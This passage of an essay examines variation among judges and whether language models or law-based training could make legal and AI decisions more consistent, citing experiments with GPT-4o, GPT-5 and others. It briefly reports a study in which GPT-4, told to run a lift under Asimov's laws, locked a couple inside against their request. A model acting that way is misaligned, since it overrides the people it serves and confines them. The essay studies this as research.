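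The effects on asylum that have not failed a re-examination are also small, at 1 or 2 percentage points for the previous case and about 4 for football. In Louisiana, the 6% increase in sentences applied only in the few weeks after an upset loss. By comparison, Anderson and colleagues estimated that the sentences of two typical federal judges in the same office differed by 11% to 17%, and that gap was present all year.

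Ramadan may be an exception. Summer fasts in Pakistan last several hours longer than winter ones, so at 4.2 points per extra hour of fasting, the season in which Ramadan falls could change a Muslim judge's acquittal rate by well over 10 points. That would be comparable to many of the gaps between judges, but it would apply for only one month a year, and the estimate is uncertain.

Many small influences could add up to a large one, but the total grows slowly if they are independent, because it is their variances that add. If grant rates follow a bell curve, a range of 20 points for the middle half of judges means a standard deviation of about 15 points. If ten unrelated extraneous factors each moved the chance of asylum with a standard deviation of 2 points, their combined standard deviation would be √(10 × 2²), or about 6 points. It would take about 55 such factors to equal the variation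 between judges.

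## Language models given the same cases as judges

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, does not get tired or support a football team, so it might apply the law more consistently than judges do. Researchers can test this by giving a model the same case files that judges decided in an experiment. But a model could be consistently wrong, and some legal scholars think judges are right to depart from the law at times.

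### A war crimes appeal

In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave 31 US federal judges 55 minutes to decide a real appeal from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A trial court had convicted a general of aiding war crimes for supplying the army that committed them. The judges had to decide whether the law required that he had directed his help specifically at the crimes.

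Some judges saw a precedent that supported the conviction because it held that specific direction was unnecessary, while others saw one that supported reversal. Judges also read about either a defendant who deeply regretted the violence and had helped lead a reconciliation commission, or one who showed no remorse and ridiculed the tribunal. The defendant's behaviour after the war should have made little or no difference to the appeal, although a judge might conceivably treat remorse as evidence of his intent.

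In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave the same case to OpenAI's GPT-4o, 25 times in each of the four versions. They compared its answers with those of the judges and of 91 law students whom Spamann and Klöhn tested in a follow-up. The table shows the share of convictions each group upheld, calculated from the differences and effects Posner and Saran report.

| Precedent supports | Defendant | Judges | Law students | GPT-4o |
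|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conviction | Sympathetic | 40% | 91% | 100% |
| Conviction | Unsympathetic | 100% | 92% | 96% |
| Reversal | Sympathetic | 83% | 60% | 80% |
| Reversal | Unsympathetic | 88% | 61% | 72% |

In Posner and Saran's regression, judges were 35 percentage points more likely to uphold the conviction when the defendant was unsympathetic, and the precedent had no reliable effect on them. A precedent favouring reversal made GPT-4o 22 points less likely to uphold the conviction, while the defendant's character had no significant effect. The law students, like GPT-4o, followed precedent and ignored sympathy.

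The judges' percentages are uncertain because each version of the case went to only about eight judges, and nearly all of the sympathy effect comes from the first two rows. Neither law nor sympathy explains why the judges upheld more convictions when the precedent supported reversal, so that result may be due to chance. GPT-4o did not always follow the precedent. It upheld 76% of convictions when the precedent supported reversal, which the law allowed because the precedent was persuasive rather than binding.

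None of the judges mentioned the defendant's character in their written opinions. Someone who read only those opinions would have thought the judges were following the law, or at least arguing about it.

Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o rule more like the judges. When they asked how many of 25 federal judges would uphold the conviction, it answered 17 or 18 for every version of the case. When they told it that real judges respond to sympathy and that it should do the same, sympathy still had no significant effect, but the effect of precedent disappeared. When they told it to decide as a legal realist in the version where sympathy and precedent conflicted, it upheld the conviction every time and defended the precedent with policy arguments.

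Only one prompt, which asked GPT-4o to assess the trial court's ruling as a legal scholar, produced a significant sympathy effect. According to Posner and Saran, GPT-4o agreed with the conviction more often when the defendant was sympathetic, which was the opposite of the effect in judges.

Among newer models, Google's Gemini 3 Pro behaved like GPT-4o, following precedent and showing no effect of sympathy, but Meta's Llama 4 Scout responded to both. Posner and Saran suggest that GPT-4o may have missed subtle details about the defendant because it worked from summaries of the trial judgment and precedent, which were too long for it. That seems unlikely because, by their own account, those details appeared only in the agreed facts and the briefs, which GPT-4o received in full.

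### A car accident in Kansas or Nebraska

In *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) gave 61 U.S. federal judges a more ordinary case than a war crimes appeal. The judges had 50 minutes to decide which state's law governed the damages for a car accident. A passenger was severely injured while a friend was driving, and a court had valued her pain and other non-economic losses at $750,000. Nebraska law would give her the full amount, but Kansas law capped such damages at $250,000.

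The judges sat in either Wyoming or South Dakota. Wyoming has a clear rule that judges apply the law of the place where the accident happened. South Dakota has a looser standard and applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. Klerman and Spamann took this to mean the state where both friends lived at the time. The accident always happened in one of the two states and the friends always lived in the other, so Wyoming and South Dakota law gave opposite answers. The experiment also varied which of the friends deserved more sympathy, for eight versions in total.

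Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, gave GPT-5 each version 25 times. The table combines the versions that differ only in sympathy and shows how many answers matched what Klerman and Spamann considered correct.

| Court | Correct law | Judges | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming | Nebraska (no cap) | 7 of 8 | 50 of 50 |
| Wyoming | Kansas (cap) | 3 of 5 | 50 of 50 |
| South Dakota | Nebraska (no cap) | 16 of 25 | 50 of 50 |
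| South Dakota | Kansas (cap) | 6 of 23 | 50 of 50 |

GPT-5 gave the correct answer in all 200 runs, and the judges did so in 32 of 61 cases (52%). Sympathy had no significant effect on either GPT-5 or the judges. Posner and Saran checked whether GPT-5 might have learned the answers from Klerman and Spamann's article, and found that it could not identify the source of the materials.

The judges' 52% depends partly on how many of them received each version. Of the 61 judges, 48 decided under the South Dakota standard, and 46% of those gave the correct answer, compared with 77% of those under the Wyoming rule. If all eight versions count equally, the figure is 61%.

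A more serious problem is that the South Dakota standard may not have a single correct answer. Judges applying it must consider several connections to each state, including the place of the injury, and according to its official commentary, a shared home state is only "likely" to have the most significant relationship. Posner and Saran therefore doubt that a judge who chose the place of the accident was necessarily wrong. If they are right, the only clear errors are the three under the Wyoming rule, and GPT-5's perfect score in South Dakota means that it always chose the same permissible answer.

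However, 14 of the 26 South Dakota judges who gave the unexpected answer mistakenly wrote that the friends lived in different states. The driver had moved after the accident, but the test concerns where people lived when it happened. GPT-4o, which Posner and Saran had tried first, made the same mistake in 12 of its 21 wrong answers.

The judges also seem to have disliked the cap. They gave the unexpected answer in 19 of the 28 cases where the correct law imposed it, but in only 10 of the 33 where it did not. Two of the three Wyoming judges who departed from the rule openly relied on a public policy exception to avoid the cap. Klerman and Spamann's own summary of the experiment, published by Lutzi (2023) in *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, also reports some bias towards the plaintiff. Posner and Saran treat dislike of the cap as a plausible but unproven explanation because the sample was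 small.

### Whether departing from the law can be a strength

Posner and Saran argue that judges' willingness to bend the law may be one of their strengths. No legislature can foresee every case, so a judge who applies a rule regardless of the consequences will sometimes reach a result that almost everyone considers absurd or unjust. Judges help keep public confidence in the law by avoiding such results. Judges also differ in philosophy and experience, and Posner and Saran doubt that a model could reproduce that variety.

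New York law tells judges deciding bail to consider only whether a defendant is likely to flee, but many also consider public safety and the seriousness of the crime. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues found in 2018 that a statistical model predicted flight much better than judges, and could have reduced jailing by 41.9% without any increase in crime. A formalist would conclude that judges should follow the model. A realist might answer that the judges were adapting a narrow statute to real public concerns.

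The damages cap is perhaps a better example. In 2019, after the car accident experiment, the Kansas Supreme Court struck down the cap because it violated the right to a jury trial. Judges who had avoided the cap reached the result that Kansas law would soon require. GPT-5, given the older law, applied the cap every time the choice-of-law test selected Kansas law. But the Kansas court changed the law openly and for every later plaintiff. When a trial judge avoids the cap without saying so, only that plaintiff benefits, and the next one's damages still depend on which judge hears the case.

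Posner and Saran's other main argument is that GPT-4o ruled like the law students. If its formalism made it a better judge than the professionals, they reason, then students must be better judges too, which few people would accept. But professional judges may be better than students at running a trial, questioning witnesses or settling a dispute and still be worse at ignoring a defendant's personality when they read an appeal, which is the only one of these skills the experiment tested. It is also not obvious that years on the bench would teach a judge anything useful about whether a general's later remorse should affect his conviction for aiding war crimes.

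Another difficulty for the argument is that the judges did not mention sympathy. An appeals court can review a public policy exception that a judge writes down, but not an influence the judge never mentions. Posner and Saran think this silence may also explain why models are formalists. Models learn from judicial opinions and textbooks, which tell what Posner calls the "official story" of judging, that judges simply apply the law.

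The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports a lecture in which Posner added that models cannot reliably explain their own decisions either. Even when a case is so close that either answer would be acceptable, he would prefer a human to flip the coin "so we can argue about it".

### Choosing between law and justice

Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, tested more directly whether models can balance a rule against fairness in a particular case. They compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with ordinary people and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments that used short invented cases and covered about 50,000 decisions.

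The people took both law and fairness into account. The models mostly did not. If Katz and Zamir told them to follow the law, they largely ignored justice, and if they told them to decide according to justice, they disregarded the legal rules. Asking for reasons or supplying precedents made little difference, although both affected people's decisions. Telling the models to consider sympathy, or to predict what judges would do, made them somewhat less rigid, but they remained far more rigid than people. (GPT-4o had been more stubborn about sympathy in the war crimes case, so the effect of such prompts may depend on the facts.)

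The models' decisions also contained far less noise than people's. Katz and Zamir consider greater consistency generally a virtue but discuss its shortcomings. One drawback follows from their results. If a model's answer depends mainly on whether its instructions mention law or justice, the person who writes the instructions makes much of the decision in every case in advance. Discretion then moves from the judge to that person, much as critics of the sentencing guidelines say it moved to prosecutors.

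### Repetition, wording and version

Posner and Saran accept that running one model repeatedly is more like questioning one person many times, so GPT-5's 200 runs are not equivalent to 200 judges. Variation between runs is a form of occasion noise, whereas variation between judges also includes their lasting differences. GPT-5 showed no occasion noise in the car accident experiment. Finding the equivalent of level and pattern noise requires comparing different models.

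Models have been much less consistent on harder questions. For *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) wrote 500 questions based on real disputes, each with the facts, both sides' arguments and a choice of which side should win. They asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 the identical question several times, with the temperature, which controls the randomness in a model's choice of words, set to zero. The models still sometimes picked different winners for the same question. According to Posner and Saran, some models did this on as many as half of the questions.

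Small changes in wording can have a similar effect. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) tested 15 models on 138 questions about the ordinary meaning of words, a common issue in interpreting statutes and contracts. The researchers varied the phrasing of each question but not its content. Only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and question (0.4%) produced the same judgment under every phrasing. This is a strict test, because a single different answer counts as a failure, but models that rarely changed their answers would have passed it far more often.

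These results do not contradict GPT-5's perfect record. The car accident file contained a rule or line of cases that pointed fairly clearly to one answer, while Blair-Stanek and Van Durme deliberately chose hard questions. They also tested older models. When Posner and Saran rewrote GPT-5's instructions to say that it was in an experiment, it still gave the correct answer every time. But one new set of instructions for one case is a much weaker test than dozens of rephrased questions, so GPT-5 may be less consistent where the law is less clear.

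Differences between models are easier to demonstrate. In the car accident case, Gemini 3 Pro, like GPT-5, followed the law in 100% of runs. The rate was 92% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 90% for GPT-4o, 79% for o4-mini, 75% for Llama 4 Maverick, and 50% each for Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1. Some of the weaker models showed the same patterns as the judges, such as avoiding the damages cap. Sympathy did not affect any model's rulings.

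GPT-4.1 scored 50% because it always chose the law of the state where the friends lived, which was the expected answer in every South Dakota case and the wrong one in every Wyoming case. GPT-4o and GPT-5 both followed the Wyoming rule every time. A court that moved from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 and then to GPT-5 would have reversed its answer in every Wyoming case of this kind, then reversed it again, although the law had not changed. Litigants would have experienced this as a large case of occasion noise, because the result would have depended on which version the court was using when their case came up.

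The temperature setting can also affect a model's rulings. In the war crimes case, Posner and Saran found that GPT-4.1 tended to follow precedent at a temperature of 1.0 and to depart from it at 0.7. Rizner's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes choosing a language model as an exercise of legal judgment. Rizner works for a legal technology company, but the Wyoming results support this view.

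### Models that read the same principle differently

Developers already use written principles to train AI systems. In Constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced, a model interprets a list of principles and judges whether responses comply with them. Those judgments help train the final system.

In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) give an example of how a language model can go wrong when applying rules. They told GPT-4 to operate a lift under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction. In the scenario, the city was in lockdown because of a deadly virus, and a couple who seemed unaware of this asked for the lobby. GPT-4 locked them in the lift for their own safety, but later released them on the grounds that keeping them there might do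 more harm.

To measure disagreement, He and colleagues took 56 principles from the constitution for Anthropic's model Claude and rewrote each as a rule. They asked five open models, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, whether the responses in 1,000 real conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations, and for two rules this happened in more than 85%. One of the two required a response to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", and the other required it to recognise a right to equality and fair treatment.

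These figures are higher than the rate at which two models would disagree. If the answers are yes or no, a split among five models is either four to one, in which case 4 of the 10 pairs disagree, or three to two, in which case 6 do. For the two worst rules, two randomly chosen models would still disagree often about one sentence, in somewhere between 34% (0.85 × 0.4) and 60% of conversations.

He and colleagues then tried to reduce it by borrowing methods of interpretation from law. They gave all five models the same instruction about how to read a rule, such as to read it narrowly, according to its text, or broadly, according to its purpose. They tested 12 such instructions on the five rules that had caused the most disagreement, using 5,000 conversations. Their measure of disagreement for each conversation was entropy, which for yes-or-no answers is

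H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

where p is the share of models that answer yes. It is zero if all five agree, 0.72 if they split four to one, and 0.97 if they split three to two.

Average entropy was highest, or nearly so, when the models had no instruction about interpretation. How much an instruction helped depended on the rule being interpreted. Many of the 12 instructions reduced disagreement about a rule against making unsupported assumptions about the user, but only a few did so for the rule about humanity's benefit. Such instructions can therefore make models more consistent, but they don't remove the disagreement, and a developer would have to find out which ones work for each rule. He et al. also report greater consistency from rewriting the ambiguous rules themselves, as a government agency might clarify a vague statute.

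Five models told to read a rule narrowly may all miss its purpose, and judges have long disagreed about whether to read rules narrowly or broadly. Without instructions, all five models tended to read the rules broadly, so a vote among them would probably reproduce that tendency.

### One model in every court

If every court used the same version of one model with identical instructions, disparities between judges would disappear. The outcome of an asylum case in San Francisco would no longer depend on which judge was assigned, a very large change given how much asylum judges' grant rates differ. Any remaining noise would come from randomness in the model or from differences in how lawyers presented similar cases.

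But the model would repeat any error in every similar case. In the Wyoming version of the car accident, 3 of 13 judges gave the wrong answer, and two randomly chosen judges would have disagreed about a third of the time. GPT-4.1 gave the same wrong answer in every run, so asking it a dozen times and taking the majority answer would not have helped.

Even if a model makes no more mistakes than judges do, its mistakes will fall on different people. Suppose judges decide 5% of cases wrongly, more or less at random, and a model gets every case right except those involving one type of claim, which make up 5% of the total. The judges' mistakes will be spread over all kinds of litigants, most of whom could have won before a different judge. The model's mistakes will all fall on people with that type of claim, who could not win in any court that used it.

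Disagreement between judges also helps expose errors. When two courts reach opposite results on the same point, lawyers notice and a higher court may resolve the conflict. If every court uses the same model, these conflicts don't arise, and an appeals court that relies on that model is likely to repeat the lower court's error.

On the other hand, a consistent error is easier to find by testing and to correct everywhere at once. A hundred runs showed that GPT-4.1 never applied the Wyoming rule, but nobody can give a sitting judge the same case a hundred times. Such tests work best where people already agree on the answer, as they do about the Wyoming rule. They are much less useful for disputed questions, such as whether "Guatemalan women" are a particular social group, on which two San Francisco judges disagreed.

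Errors can spread this way even if courts do not replace judges with models. The University of Chicago Law School cites surveys suggesting that most federal judges already use AI tools in some way. Judges who consult the same model on the same question may start to agree more often, and a researcher who saw only their rulings could not tell whether they agreed because they had applied the law correctly or because they had repeated the model's mistake.

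## Whether law as applied is steady enough to guide AI

Judges who consult the same model may agree more often. Under legal alignment, by contrast, AI systems could learn from judges who disagree. Supporters of legal alignment mostly appeal to the law's legitimacy rather than its consistency, so large differences between judges could weaken the case for it without refuting it.

### The case for law

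*Law Informs Code* (Nay, 2023) starts from the problem that nobody can list the right action for every situation an AI system might meet, just as no legislature can foresee every case to which a statute will apply. Law copes partly by using standards, open instructions such as "take reasonable care". Courts work out what a standard requires as cases arise, and their decisions guide people in similar situations. Nay thinks AI systems could learn to handle new situations in much the same way.

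He also thinks law has a better claim to represent society's values than anything else developers could use. Philosophers disagree about which ethical theory is right, and no institution has the authority to choose one for everyone. Surveys and paid raters record opinions without settling the conflicts between them. In a democracy, legislators risk losing their jobs if they misjudge what the public wants, and courts conclusively settle disputes over what a law means. When opinion changes, legislatures can amend the law, and an AI system that follows the law would change with it.

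Nay accepts that law partly reflects who has held political power, and that legal records contain racial, gender and political biases. He still concludes that law, if read properly, offers "the most legitimate computational comprehension of societal values available". He is comparing law with the alternatives, so showing that law is flawed is not enough to refute him.

Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) make a more modest claim in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, a survey of the field. They treat law as a "lower bound" that an AI system needs to meet, though meeting it doesn't guarantee good behavior. For example, a legally aligned system would not hack into a computer or trade on inside information, even if the laws against doing so formally apply only to people. They also argue that legislators and courts work more openly than the companies that write the rules for chatbots, and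 that officials often have to give reasons for their decisions.

Developers can use law to guide AI by having a system obey the content of legal rules, teaching it how lawyers interpret unclear instructions, or borrowing legal structures for relationships of trust. For instance, a financial assistant could follow the law of agency by staying within the authority its user gave it and asking when an instruction is unclear.

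### The objection

The evidence on judges suggests the following argument against these proposals:

1. An AI system would learn its values from law.
2. Law reaches people as rulings, so what a law means in practice is what judges decide.
3. Judges often decide comparable cases differently.
4. Therefore, the system would be learning from an unstable target.

The studies of asylum courts and federal sentencing strongly support the claim that judges differ, even if the disputed findings about meals and heat are wrong. How much they differ depends on the kind of case. The gaps between asylum judges are very large, while two typical federal judges in the same office differed by 11% of the average sentence when the sentencing guidelines were binding. An AI system that learned from rulings would therefore get much steadier guidance in some areas of law than in others.

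The argument also assumes that the system would learn from rulings and that rulings are a fair sample of how law works, and both assumptions are easier to dispute.

### Statutes and doctrine instead of outcomes

An AI system could work out its own answer from the statute, the binding precedents and the accepted methods of interpretation. It would not need to copy one judge's harshness or another's dislike of a damages cap. In at least one experiment, language models applied a clear rule more consistently than judges did.

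Much of what Kolt and colleagues propose would work this way. For example, a rule that an assistant should ask about unclear instructions does not depend on how judges in Miami decide asylum claims. Nay relies more heavily on rulings. He would use case law to teach a system how statutes apply to particular facts, and he treats a court's opinion as the final test of whether the system has understood the law. That test has no single correct answer if two judges in the same courthouse would give opposite opinions.

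Statutes and doctrine also leave many questions open. The two San Francisco judges applied the same precedent but disagreed about whether Guatemalan women are a particular social group. An AI system that ignored both rulings would still have to decide whether they are one.

Caputo, in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, describes how judges make such choices. A judge looks for a pattern in earlier decisions and extends it to the new case, but the precedents may support several rules equally well. The judge then has to consider justice, policy or principle. Caputo compares this to a language model, which extends patterns in its training data and needs further guidance when several responses are plausible. If he is right, a developer who only tells a model to follow doctrine leaves it without guidance in the cases where judges disagree most.

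Even simple rules can produce different results. Nay cites an experiment in which 52 programmers each wrote software to enforce speed limits. When the researchers ran all the programs on the same driving data, the number and type of citations varied significantly. A speed limit doesn't specify whether a driver who breaks it, slows down and breaks it again has committed one offence or two.

Doctrine can also differ from place to place. Each federal appeals court covers a region, called a circuit, and its rulings bind only the trial courts within that circuit. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Court of Appeals*, nearly 100 disagreements between circuits emerged or widened in 2025 and remained unresolved at the time of the report. An AI system that followed doctrine perfectly would therefore have to treat the same conduct differently in different states. This variation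 is at least public and predictable, because lawyers can look up which rule applies before a case is assigned to a judge.

Ignoring outcomes would also discard useful information. Kolt and colleagues point out that legislators write many laws expecting officials to enforce them only some of the time. Most people think a driver may break the speed limit in a medical emergency, and police and courts can make allowances even if the speed limit mentions no exception. A system that had read only the rule might refuse to help the driver. Developers who want to avoid the noise in rulings would need a way to keep the information about when officials make exceptions.

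### Disputes that never reach a judge

Law also guides people who never go to court. Most people pay their debts and keep their contracts without a judge's order, and many who do have a dispute settle it before trial. If the disputes that reach a judge are unusually hard, disagreement between judges will overstate how uncertain the law is in everyday cases.

Priest and Klein (1984), in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, argued that tried cases are not a random sample of all disputes. Klerman and Lee, in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, set out the reasoning. Imagine arranging accident claims along a line according to how careless the defendant was. The law picks a point on the line, and the plaintiff wins every case beyond it. Both sides know where that point is, but each can only estimate where their own case falls. They go to trial if

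P₁ − P₂ > (C − S) / J

where P₁ is the plaintiff's estimate of the chance that the plaintiff will win, P₂ is the defendant's estimate of the same chance, C is the total cost of a trial to both sides, S is the total cost of settling, and J is the amount at stake.

Suppose $100,000 is at stake, a trial would cost the two sides $30,000 in total, and settling would cost $10,000. A trial then costs $20,000 more than settling, or 20% of the stakes, so they go to trial only if the plaintiff's estimate of the chance that the plaintiff wins is more than 20 percentage points higher than the defendant's.

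Suppose a plaintiff believes a case is exactly on the line between winning and losing, and so estimates a 50% chance of winning. If the defendant thinks the case is weaker by one standard deviation of the error in such estimates, the defendant puts the plaintiff's chance at 16%. The gap is 34 points, so they go to trial. If the plaintiff instead believes the case falls two standard deviations short of the line, and the defendant again thinks it is one standard deviation weaker, their estimates are about 2% and 0.1%. They disagree about the facts as much as before, but both expect the defendant to win, so they settle.

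An example with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose that out of 1,000 disputes, 900 are clear and any two judges would agree on them, while 100 are close and two judges would disagree on them half the time. Two judges would then disagree in 5% of all disputes. But if 2% of the clear disputes and half of the close ones go to trial, courts will hear 18 clear cases and 50 close ones, and two judges would disagree in 25 of those 68 cases, or 37%.

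Klerman and Lee find strong support for the claim that tried cases are not a random sample. They are more doubtful about Priest and Klein's prediction that, under certain conditions, plaintiffs will win close to 50% of trials. Most other models of litigation do not support it, and the evidence for it is modest. Not every model predicts that close cases are the ones that go to trial. In some, one side has private information, and lopsided cases may be more likely to reach a judge. Researchers therefore cannot assume that trials are typical disputes or that every trial is a close call.

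A settlement doesn't show that the law was clear either. Suppose half the judges in a court would award a plaintiff $100,000 and the other half would award nothing. If the parties know this but don't yet know which judge they will get, they may both value the claim at $50,000 and settle. They would settle because they agree about the odds, even though the law is as uncertain as it would have been at trial.

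Selection may explain why contract law looks less certain in court than in business, but it does not explain away the gaps between judges in asylum and sentencing, where they differ most. An asylum applicant usually cannot settle for a partial grant, so judges decide easy claims as well as hard ones. (Asylum officers approve some strong claims before they reach court, but only in affirmative cases.) A defendant who pleads guilty avoids a trial, but a judge still has to choose the sentence. In the Second Circuit experiment, judges often disagreed about whether to impose prison even though the organisers had looked for ordinary files.

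### Agreement on appeal

Appeals are another way to check whether hard cases exaggerate disagreement, because several judges decide the same case. The US Supreme Court chooses nearly all the cases it hears, often because lower courts have disagreed. The Washington Times (2025) reported that 42% of the argued cases the Court decided in the 2024–25 term were unanimous, down from half two years earlier. Only 9% split the six Republican appointees from the other three justices.

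Nine people are less likely to be unanimous than two are to agree. If each justice independently had a 90% chance of voting for the side with the better argument, all nine would agree in about 39% of cases (0.9⁹), but any given pair would agree in 82%. A unanimity rate of 42% is therefore compatible with individual justices agreeing often, even in cases the court selected for their difficulty.

The federal appeals courts usually sit in panels of three, but all the active judges of a court can rehear an important case together, or "en banc". In the Sixth Circuit, which covers four states from Michigan to Tennessee, the National Law Review counted only two unanimous en banc decisions in ten years, out of a total that its figures imply was about 38. If each of 16 judges had a 90% chance of voting for the better side, about seven of the 38 would be expected to be unanimous. The judges rehear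 very few cases this way, so their disagreements are weak evidence about the thousands of appeals that stay with a panel.

Most of those appeals seem to be routine. According to U.S. Courts, the regional appeals courts issued a final opinion or order in 24,318 cases decided on the merits in the year to September 2025. About 86% of these rulings were unpublished, which generally means they don't bind later panels. Judges tend to leave an opinion unpublished when they think the case adds nothing new to the law. The high share of unpublished rulings is only indirect evidence of agreement, since a busy court may also use them to save time. One Fifth Circuit judge has accused colleagues of leaving a decision unpublished to discourage the full court from rehearing it.

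Judges on a panel also agree in public more often than they do in private. In *The Judicial Voice on the Courts of Appeals* (Larsen and Devins, 2026), more than 25 federal appeals judges explain when and why they write separate opinions. Their courts have a strong tradition of seeking consensus, and a dissent means extra work for the judge who writes it and often for the majority, which may feel it has to respond. A judge with mild doubts may therefore sign the majority opinion. Larsen and Devins report that separate opinions are becoming more common, partly because presidents have appointed more polarised judges. A change in dissent rates may therefore reflect how willing judges are to dissent as well as how difficult the cases are.

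Something like the reverse seems to have happened at the Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals, after it stopped giving cases to Pauline Newman, a judge who often dissented. Above the Law's *Federal Circuit Dissents Plummet After Pauline Newman's Ersatz Impeachment* (2026) quotes an analysis of the two years that followed. Dissents fell to about half the earlier rate for panels that didn't include her, so the loss of her own dissents cannot explain the whole drop. The cases may have been unusually easy, but the other judges may also have become less willing to disagree.

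Trial judges can also differ widely in their sentences even when appeals judges are unanimous. Appeals courts defer to a trial judge's choice of sentence, so three judges may all uphold a five-year term that none of them would have imposed. They might uphold another judge's two-year term for the same crime too. An AI system could learn from these rulings that both sentences are lawful, but not which one to choose.

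### Company rules and human raters

Kolt and colleagues respond to the worry about unclear law by noting that any instruction in natural language can be ambiguous, including those developers already give to AI systems. For instance, OpenAI's published rules for its models require them to uphold fairness but illustrate the principle with only a few short examples. Courts have dealt with phrases like that for centuries, and they have precedents, settled maxims for reading statutes, and rules about who can change the rules and how.

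It would be unfair to reject law as noisy and then use something noisier. Developers often train models on people's ratings of answers, and the raters disagree. Nay cites researchers who built large collections of moral judgments and acknowledge that the labels reflect the outlooks of the people who supplied them. Developers also use AI models as raters, and these disagree too. In 2025, He and colleagues tested five models, and for each of the 20 most divisive rules, two of the models chosen at random would have disagreed in at least a fifth of the conversations.

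That figure cannot show whether judges or raters are noisier, because the models were checking single sentences against chatbot conversations, while the judges in the asylum studies had to decide whether to believe a witness and apply a statute. A fair comparison would give judges, paid raters and models the same cases. Companies also have the practical advantage of being able to rewrite an ambiguous rule in an afternoon. Kolt and colleagues note that Anthropic has already tried to give more guidance about conflicts between values in its revised constitution.

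Their reply is weakened by the fact that judges already use the legal methods it recommends. Asylum judges have statutes, precedents, maxims of interpretation and a board of appeal, and they still rule differently from one another after using all of these. Tighter rules can help, as the federal sentencing guidelines probably did, and shared instructions about interpretation made the five models agree more often on some principles. But a developer who adopts legal methods should expect them to reduce disagreement without eliminating it.

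Noise also affects Nay's argument from legitimacy. Voters arguably chose a statute, at least indirectly, but they did not choose to have a claim succeed before one judge and fail before another. Kolt and colleagues themselves say the rule of law requires public rules that officials apply equally and without arbitrariness. An asylum court where the judge's identity can decide the case falls well short of that. So the more a system learns from individual rulings rather than statutes, the less legitimacy it gets from elections.

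### Averaging over many judges

A model that learns from thousands of rulings does not have to copy any particular judge. If the judges' differences are random, they will partly cancel out. Suppose the judges on a large court grant asylum at rates with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The average rate of a random sample of n judges then has a standard error of

20 / √n

For 25 judges this is 20 / 5, or 4 points. A model that learned from those 25 would usually come within 8 points of the whole court's average, while one that learned from a single judge could easily be 20 or 30 points away.

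An AI system trained on rulings that vary from judge to judge therefore need not be erratic. It could learn the most common answer and give it every time, or it could learn the whole range of answers and pick among them at random, which would reproduce the lottery that applicants face now. Kolt and colleagues warn that systems whose output is partly random could make important decisions more arbitrary. Developers can largely avoid this by choosing how the system selects an answer from what it has learned.

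Averaging does not reduce an error that the judges share. Suppose most of the judges read the law too narrowly, so the court's average grant rate is 10 points below the correct rate. The table shows the root mean squared error, which is the square root of the squared bias plus the squared standard error.

| Judges in the sample | Standard error, in points | Typical error with a shared bias of 10 points |
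|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 22.4 |
| 25 | 4 | 10.8 |
| 100 | 2 | 10.2 |
| 400 | 1 | 10.0 |

Sampling 25 judges instead of one halves the typical error, but increasing the sample to 400 hardly changes it further and may make the developers more confident in the wrong answer.

The sample may also be unrepresentative. Nay cites research on bias in the pool of published appeals court opinions. A developer who used only published opinions would miss about 86% of the rulings that the regional appeals courts issued in 2024–25, probably the more routine ones. Adding more published opinions would not correct this.

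Averaging across judges also doesn't help when most of them shift in the same direction. Most of the asylum judges who served throughout 2021 to 2026 became harsher, and a model trained on the later rulings would have learned to deny far more claims, however many judges it sampled. Nay and Kolt and colleagues count law's ability to update itself as a strength, and it is one when a legislature passes a new statute. But a system that tracks rulings would follow a change caused by pressure on judges just as readily, and grant rates alone would not show which kind of change had occurred.

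A precise average can also match no judge's view. The standard deviation of 20 points might come from judges spread evenly around the middle or from two camps. If half the judges grant 20% of claims and the other half grant 60%, the average is 40% and the standard deviation is 20 points. A sample of 25 judges would still estimate the average to within a few points, but no judge grants 40% of claims. The two camps may disagree about something important, such as how much benefit of the doubt to give a frightened witness. A model that settled on 40% would replace two defensible positions with a compromise that nobody had argued for.

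Courts preserve this kind of disagreement by publishing dissents. Larsen and Devins cite Judge Marsha Berzon of the Ninth Circuit, who thinks the possibility of dissent helps judges avoid groupthink. An AI system could do something similar by reporting that judges are split and explaining why, instead of giving a single answer. This would suit a system that advises people, but not one that has to decide.

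Even where there is only one camp, an average grant rate does not show which claims a system should grant. That depends on how judges would vote on each claim. If 60% of judges would grant a claim, a majority of 25 randomly chosen judges would grant it about 85% of the time, so pooling their votes would be much more reliable than asking one judge. But courts almost never collect 25 votes on one asylum claim, so a model has to combine rulings on claims that look similar. Someone has to decide which similarities count, and judges often disagree about that.

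### A limit on conduct or a full account of what is good

How much this matters depends on how developers use law. They might use it as a limit, so that a system pursues its user's goals but does not commit fraud or break into computers. Or they might use it as a full account of what is good, from which a system could work out what to do in any situation.

Law is fairly steady where it matters most as a limit on what AI does. Judges may sentence the same hacker very differently, but they rarely disagree about whether breaking into a bank's network is a crime. Sentencing disparity is disagreement about how to sentence someone who has already broken the law, and an AI system doesn't need to resolve that disagreement to obey the law.

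The law is less certain at its edges, but a system can often stay away from them, and noise in rulings helps show where they begin. Suppose one judge in five would call a sales tactic fraudulent. A system that follows the majority would use the tactic, but a more cautious one would treat the disagreement as a warning and choose another tactic or ask its user. If it could consult 25 judges, it would be unlikely to miss the risk, because the chance that at least one would object is over 99% (1 − 0.8²⁵).

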